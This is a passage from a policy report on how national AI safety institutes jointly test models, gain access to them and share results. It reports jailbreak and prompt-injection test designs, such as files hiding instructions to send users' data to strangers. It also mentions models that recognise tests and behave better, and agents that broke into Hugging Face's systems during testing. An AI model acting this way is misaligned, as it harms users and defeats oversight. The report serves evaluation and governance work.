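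China had attended the Bletchley Park summit, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" from the network. The members do not appear to have given an official reason. China had not signed the Seoul Statement, but signing cannot have been essential, because Kenya was a member and had not signed either. China also had no obvious institute to send in 2024, since a group of Chinese research bodies presented itself as the country's counterpart only in February 2025.

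Politics probably matters more now. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, which houses the American institute, lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of US participation. That aim makes an invitation to China unlikely, though it reflects American policy in 2026 and does not explain who joined in 2024. Any exchange between the two countries has to take place outside the network.

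The network's members have made few commitments to each other. Their mission statement covers research, joint tests and technical tools, but it promises to share results only "as appropriate", so a member could keep every result to itself without breaking a rule. The network cannot order a test, demand a transcript or make a developer give anyone access to its model. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025. A UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. In practice, Britain has led the writing of guidance.

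Britain took on this role after a meeting in San Diego, where the members also confirmed they were dropping "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name. The two oldest institutes had already changed their own names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with instructions to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

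The members presented the network's new name as a shift of focus towards the science of measurement. The name also fitted their earlier work, since all three of their joint tests took place before the change and concentrated on methods.

### Three joint tests

#### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could already download. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Two of these were so easy for current models that the institutes could learn little about Llama from the scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) accepted this because the aim was to learn how to test together.

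One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short texts and includes some that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 70 per cent, for example, a model scores about 79.

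| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one. To find out why, the three institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that picks the final answer out of the model's reply, and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the correction, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

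The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. American staff spent more time improving their prompt and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British one. The reported margins of error, 0.3 and 0.4 points, were far too small to explain the gap. A government that received only the two scores might think they came from different models.

The institutes could easily settle the GSM8K discrepancy because the files contained nothing sensitive. The model was public and the questions were school arithmetic. If two institutes disagreed about Larkfield's unreleased model, they would need to compare the same kinds of files, which would contain attack methods and trade secrets.

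#### Ten languages

The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. A second exercise, published in February 2025, put this into practice. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of that exercise. The United States is not on the list of participants.

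*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, other crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others tried to bypass the model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, Australia repeated them in Mandarin, and Japan repeated them in Japanese. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and reviewers at the institutes checked its judgments in the languages they knew.

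Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85 per cent of the time on average and the other's 74 per cent. The published results do not show which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

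The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

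Reviewers also had to consider their own country's law. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Institutes that share a result like this have to say which law they applied.

#### Agents

The third exercise accompanied a network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain the work on hacking. The United States was again not listed as a participant, although the hacking tests used code that its institute had written.

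*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents attempted 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, and a harmless one by completing it without falling for the trap. On average, one agent passed 46 per cent of its tasks and the other 23 per cent.

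These rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because the low scores reflect both unsafe behaviour and poor tool use. Agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English because they could not use the tools properly.

Using AI judges was riskier here than in the language tests. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

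For the hacking tests, staff from Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran two open-source models on 119 puzzles from two public collections. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. One model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder collection, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes.

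That result may already be out of date. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so testing it with a limit that was generous for 2025 models would badly underestimate its abilities. The two published accounts also contradict each other about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Seah and colleagues found that raising it hurt model E and left model F unaffected, while UK AISI reports the reverse.

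None of the three exercises is known to have used an unreleased model or secret results. The testers took or adapted almost all the tasks from public collections, though Kenya wrote ten new ones. They did not name the models in the third exercise. One of the agents and one of the AI judges were closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download them, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that either was unreleased. The members chose material for which L, the loss from a leak in the sharing rule B > p × L, was close to zero.

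### What the members agree on

In February 2026, after the San Diego meeting, the members published a short statement of what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should match prompts and settings to the purpose, check the quality of their results (for example by reading transcripts), and estimate how uncertain the results are. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and give the main findings in words non-specialists can follow. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

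Few testers would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are harder:

- whether each test should rest on a theory of how the ability could cause harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI product as well as the model inside it
- what information evaluators should share and what they should keep to themselves

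The members recognised that sharing methods openly can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. They thought this was less of a problem for tests of harmless abilities, such as those in public benchmarks, but did not agree on a rule for sharing.

The best-practice document of July 2026 covers a narrower subject, automated evaluations, in more detail. In these, software or another AI model grades the answers. NAAIMES wrote the document for private testing firms and other outside evaluators. Its most specific advice is to divide the questions into three separate groups: a handful for early experiments, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. With a 100-question benchmark, that might mean 4, 72 and 24 questions. As in the Larkfield test, the scored questions stay out of the tuning, but scoring so few questions makes the result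 less precise. If the model's true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error with 24 questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or about 10 percentage points. NAAIMES says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

The document also recommends keeping full logs, comparing an AI judge's verdicts with human ones, and checking for cheating, such as a model searching online for the answers. It does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, or how to detect that a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention it.

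The members left out safeguard tests, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. The document also does not explain how to write new tests or interpret results. It would give Larkfield's institute useful advice on logs and tuning, but none on handling a working jailbreak or a transcript of a network attack. The members hope to cover more, and UK AISI reports that they will focus particularly on agents next.

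### The British-American channel

Britain and the United States made a closer arrangement before the network existed. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what each side intends to do. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned to develop a common approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", which goes well beyond the network's mission statement.

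They would do so, however, only as national laws and contracts allow. The contract condition gives developers some control. If Larkfield's agreement with its home institute forbids passing transcripts to a foreign government, the institute cannot send them under the memorandum, even if it trusts its partner.

Soon after a test on a public model, the US and UK institutes went on to test an unreleased one. In autumn 2024 both had access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release and published a report in November covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

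Only the American institute published its biology results. It tested the model on a public set of multiple-choice questions and found that, with software tools, the model could beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time".

Both institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In their second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they reached different views of how good it was at hacking. Each counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

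| Tester and puzzles | o1 | Best of the other models compared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 40 public puzzles | 45% | 35% |
| United Kingdom, puzzles for technical non-experts | 79% | 90% |
| United Kingdom, puzzles for cybersecurity apprentices | 46% | 46% |

In the American institute's tests, o1 clearly outperformed the models already available, but in the British institute's tests it matched or trailed them. The difference may come from the choice of puzzles, since the British institute used 47, 32 of them private. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, so the institutes had to adapt their software. If either institute had tested alone, readers would have seen only one of these results.

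Specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts from the American hacking tests of o1. A developer or foreign partner that gives transcripts to a testing institute may therefore also be giving them to an intelligence agency.

These two reports are the best public evidence that governments have worked together on sensitive AI evaluations. Two institutes tested the same unreleased models at the same time and discussed what they found. It is less clear how much material they shared, and neither report establishes that Britain gave the United States its private puzzles or unpublished biology findings.

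Less is known about the channel between the British and American institutes in 2026. NAAIMES cites their joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs, so they were still working together on methods. There was also a dispute that year over British access to models. No joint pre-release report like those of 2024 is publicly known from 2026, but the institutes could be exchanging results privately.

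### Methods or secrets?

As far as is publicly known, the network's members mainly pool their testing methods. They have tested released models using mostly public questions, and have not agreed on what they should share. Two members with a separate agreement did the more sensitive work that is known. Members could also be exchanging secret results privately, as intelligence services do, but no published network document describes a procedure for this.

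Newer tests may be harder to share than the public benchmarks used in the joint exercises. CAISSI has worked with Scale AI, an American company, on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the data is "held out" from models. That would be harder to guarantee if ten governments had copies.

Pooling methods is still worthwhile. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the network to choose urgent work that institutes can do better together than alone, such as setting common standards. The language tests fit that description, since few institutes could check answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili.

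Agreeing on testing methods could also reduce how much secret material governments need to exchange. If the American and British institutes had followed the same protocol for SQuAD 2.0, a partner could have interpreted their scores without seeing the transcripts. So far the network has published such guidance only for automated evaluations, which are a small part of what Larkfield's institute would have to report.

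## Who can grant or refuse access to a model

A testing institute can share results only for models it has tested. Anyone can download an open model, such as the version of Llama in the first joint exercise, and test it without permission. Developers usually keep their most capable models on their own servers. To get access to these, an outside body needs the developer's agreement or a law that compels the developer to cooperate. It may also need permission from the developer's home state, which can forbid access even if the developer agrees.

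| Route to the model | What it covers | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer offers, often a short period with an unreleased model | The developer does not offer the next model |
| Home state's permission | Whether foreigners may use the model at all | The government issues an order or makes a request |
| Legal compulsion | The information and access that the law lists, for firms within its reach | A court annuls the demand, legislators change the law, or the firm leaves the market |

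### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the companies promised the institute access to new models before and after release, but that the memoranda were not legally binding. Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary agreements.

A developer can avoid thorough testing without cancelling such an agreement, either by leaving the institute out when the next model is ready or by allowing three days for a test that needs three weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states that the companies largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports a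 "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies.

A government institute is in a somewhat better position than a private tester, because it may know about methods of attack that the developer has never seen. But it still has to worry that the developer will respond to a harsh report by refusing it access to the next model.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group. Anthropic switched both models off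 for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

The order was a private letter from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get US permission before letting any foreign national use the models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

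Anthropic believed that the government had heard of a jailbreak. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes the company as saying it had received only "verbal evidence", and that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate.

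The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In a letter to Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to address the models' security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity.

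Later news reports that the United States had "blocked" foreigners from Anthropic's latest models are therefore accurate, but the block covered only two models and lasted 18 days. During that time, AISI's British staff would have needed American permission to test either model, regardless of what Anthropic had promised them. It is uncertain whether export control law extends this far. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions, and lifting it did not resolve them.

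A government can also restrict access to a model by asking the company to do so. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. When a company complies with such a request, foreign testers have no formal decision to challenge.

### Britain's access in autumn 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. That month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had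 made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

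Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

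On 25 September an unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The British government's statement did not mention the request. It said AISI "continues to work closely with the US government", and with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately reply.

The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which relied on the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

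Narayan said publicly the next day that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to the Indian Express. He said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan's statement is limited evidence, because the model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models, so it is not on record that AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Unnamed officials of both governments described the request, so the evidence for it is fairly good. The evidence for the reversal is thinner, because it rests on one newspaper's report and a minister's confidence.

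It is also unclear whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. LBC presents it as the cause, and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government is consistent with that, but Bloomberg noted that the company had given no explanation. Bloomberg called the policy a change, whereas the American official described an existing practice, so it is unclear how new the policy was. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't resolve this, because American testers may have examined Astra first.

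Even a rule that only puts American testers first could take away most of a partner's testing time. Suppose Larkfield has six weeks before release and its home government reviews the model for five of them. A foreign institute then has one week, which is too short for a full examination with expert red teams. It would have to finish after release, when people could already be misusing any weakness it found.

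### What European law can demand

The European Union can require access by law. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers.

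Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Article 93 then lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

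Under Article 101 a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses information or access faces a fine of up to

max(3% of annual worldwide turnover, €15 million)

If Larkfield's turnover is €2 billion, the ceiling is €60 million. The fixed sum matters only for firms with a turnover below €500 million.

A fine of that size might not persuade Larkfield to open a model it badly wanted to protect, but the threat of losing the European market might. If a fifth of its sales are in Europe, an order to withdraw its models there would put €400 million a year at risk. AISI cannot make such a threat. A developer that refuses AISI access can go on selling to British customers, and risks at most bad publicity and the government's displeasure.

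Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore supply evaluation data to other countries, but each would first have to negotiate such an arrangement.

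#### A short record

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. A contested case could not go from a first request through an evaluation and a fine to the EU's Court of Justice in a few months. The early steps may also go unseen, because Article 91 does not require the Commission to announce its requests to companies for information. It is therefore not yet clear whether a reluctant developer would comply. The AI Office's hacking tests in the evaluation network's third joint exercise provide no evidence on this either, because the models were open-source and no developer had to grant access.

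The rules also leave unclear how much access is enough. The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what this means in practice.

#### Where the leverage ends

The Act's power over a company depends on that company wanting to sell in Europe. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, has not put that model on the European market. The same is generally true of a model that a company uses only for its own research. These may be the models foreign governments most want to know about, because developers often hold back models they consider dangerous. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, much as Euratom's inspectors do not examine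 nuclear material intended for defence.

The home state can block the Commission too. If the United States repeated its June order while the AI Office was demanding access, the company would have to keep out foreign nationals, including the Office's European staff. It would then have to break American law, risk a European fine or withdraw the model from Europe. It would probably withdraw the model, and the AI Office would have kept a possibly dangerous model off the European market without learning what it could do.

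### From access to usable evidence

An institute can get access to a model and still learn little that another government could use. Outside testers mostly send questions through an external interface and read the replies. They do not see how the model produces those replies or how the company's staff use it internally.

A model's replies alone have become weaker evidence because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings. A foreign government that receives a reassuring score needs to know what access the testers had.

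The timing of a test matters as much as its length. Until recently, testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal testing, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedded evaluation because it is preparing to do such work, but the order of events supports its point.

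The remedy is to place evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically in its own offices. METR, a non-profit testing group, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Embedding evaluators can also protect secrets, because sensitive files can stay under the company's security controls. But a foreign institute would still need permission from the company's home state. Under an order like the one in June, British evaluators working in Anthropic's offices would have lost access to the two models along with everyone else.

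Evaluators also need the freedom to report what they find. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and the access they had. They also say developers should not own the evaluating organisations or make payment depend on the findings. A developer's veto over publication might also stop an institute from sharing its findings with a partner government.

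Even a deep and freely published test may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the same problem in its title and addresses how to make results useful now that companies have promised outsiders access to their operations.

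#### Do developers act on what testers find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public signs that anyone had acted on outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models.

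They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

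The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The share of warnings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86 per cent. If Larkfield fixed a jailbreak within a day but never publicly credited the institute, the study would count no response. Companies have good reason to stay silent, since announcing a repair can draw attention to the weakness. The study also covers only published reports, while institutes send many of their most urgent findings to developers privately.

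A government without access to the model, though, cannot tell from published documents whether the developer has silently repaired a reported weakness, so it does not know whether it still needs to protect its hospitals or power grid. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. An access agreement could require the developer to answer each serious finding by a set date and to let the institute repeat the test. The institute could then tell its partners that the weakness was gone without describing how it had worked.

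## Which AI test results can be shared, and with whom

The evaluation network's members have not agreed on what to tell each other about their test results. They listed this as an open question a year after Thurnherr proposed a way to decide it. She addressed her 2025 paper to the British and American institutes, whose countries were home to leading AI companies, and argued that sharing was in both institutes' interest. If institutes agree on standards, companies do not have to meet different expectations in every country, and they gain less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. Partners can also take on part of the research.

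### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr asks two questions about any item that might be worth sharing. Could it contain a company's proprietary information, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or harm national security? Each answer can be yes, no or unclear. An institute should share the item by default only if both answers are no. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the item from the network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case, according to its country's priorities. The framework leans towards caution, since five of the nine possible pairs of answers lead to withholding and only one leads to sharing by default.

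| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software such as AISI's Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; results on models that are already on release |
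| "High Trust": keep from the network, perhaps share with an ally | Results on unreleased models; access to those models; model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and algorithmic secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The Canadian post on the same subject starts from the opposite default, with ISED wanting evaluators to be as open as possible, subject to listed exceptions. It also separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and network members, and the developer. Thurnherr instead sorts mainly by the item being shared. An institute needs to consider both the item and the audience, because the developer should get a working jailbreak on the day it is discovered, while the public perhaps never should.

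### Why release changes the answer

Scores from pre-release tests belong in the High Trust tier until the model is released, when they move to the Gray Area. Before release, competitors and foreign governments could learn something from a leak that they have no other way to learn, and the developer might stop cooperating. After release, competitors and governments can buy access to the model and test it themselves. The developer may still resent an institute that circulates detailed results without asking, so Thurnherr does not move them to the share-by-default tier.

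This reasoning assumes that a release opens the model to everyone, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The release moved results on that model into the Gray Area, although the reasons for treating them as High Trust still applied. An institute would do better to reclassify results when the model becomes generally available.

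For a safeguard weakness, the repair date matters more than the release date, because the risk rises sharply on release day only if Larkfield has not yet fixed the weakness.

### The Larkfield results, item by item

The table below applies the tiers to the hypothetical cyber test and lists the recipient, level of detail and date for each output. An "ally" is a single government with a separate agreement, like the one Britain and the United States had with each other in 2024.

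| Output | Thurnherr's tier | Recipient | Detail | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | High Trust, then Gray Area | One ally, then all members | A grade, then exact figures with the token limit and an outline of the simulated network | Before release if Larkfield agrees, then release day |
| Test tasks | Gray Area | All members | How staff wrote and checked the puzzles, with invented examples | Release day; the real puzzles only after the institute retires them |
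| Elicitation method | Gray Area | One ally | Exact prompts and tools | After release, once Larkfield's safeguards block their misuse |
| Transcripts | Not listed | One ally | Extracts to read in the institute's building | After release and any repairs |
| Safeguard weakness | Not listed | Larkfield, then all members | Exact wording for Larkfield; for members, the type of weakness and whether the repair works | Same day, then after the repair |
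| Facts about the unreleased model | High Trust | Nobody abroad | None | When Larkfield publishes them |

Only the last row follows directly from the framework. Transcripts do not appear in Thurnherr's lists. They can contain both trade secrets and a worked example of an attack, so applying her questions would keep all transcripts from the network, including harmless passages. She acknowledges that her categories are broad and need subdividing.

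Thurnherr's two questions also miss a risk in sharing the test tasks. The puzzles belong to the institute, not a company, and a simple one would teach a criminal little, so the answer to both questions could be no and the puzzles would be shared by default. But if a copy ended up in a developer's training data, the institute would have to write new ones. Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the Gray Area because criminals could use them, whereas ISED treats spoiling a test as a separate reason to withhold. An institute should add a third question about whether sharing would spoil the test.

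"Decide case by case" gives the institute little help with whether to share the elicitation method. It still has to weigh what the ally offers in return against the likelihood and harm of a leak.

AISI's results from one cyber test show how much detail an institute can publish. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

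AISI also published reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. These details help readers judge how far the result applies to their own systems. Even so, AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

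### What rivals could work on together

Thurnherr's framework covers partners in a network that does not include China. Thurnherr also co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which examines what countries such as the United States and China could safely do together. In one cold war precedent, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do this because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

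The paper considers four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by adding a backdoor (a secret means of access) to shared software.

| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
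| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out which dataset it used, and the two sides can limit the checks to facts they both know. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way to report AI incidents. They mostly record existing knowledge, although governments sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

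Evaluations are riskier because elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's abilities, can also improve a product. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and the instruction is now built into some models. A test of cyber or weapons abilities may draw on secret knowledge, and a joint test could give a rival access to the model itself. Infrastructure includes shared computers, which a rival could use to develop harmful systems.

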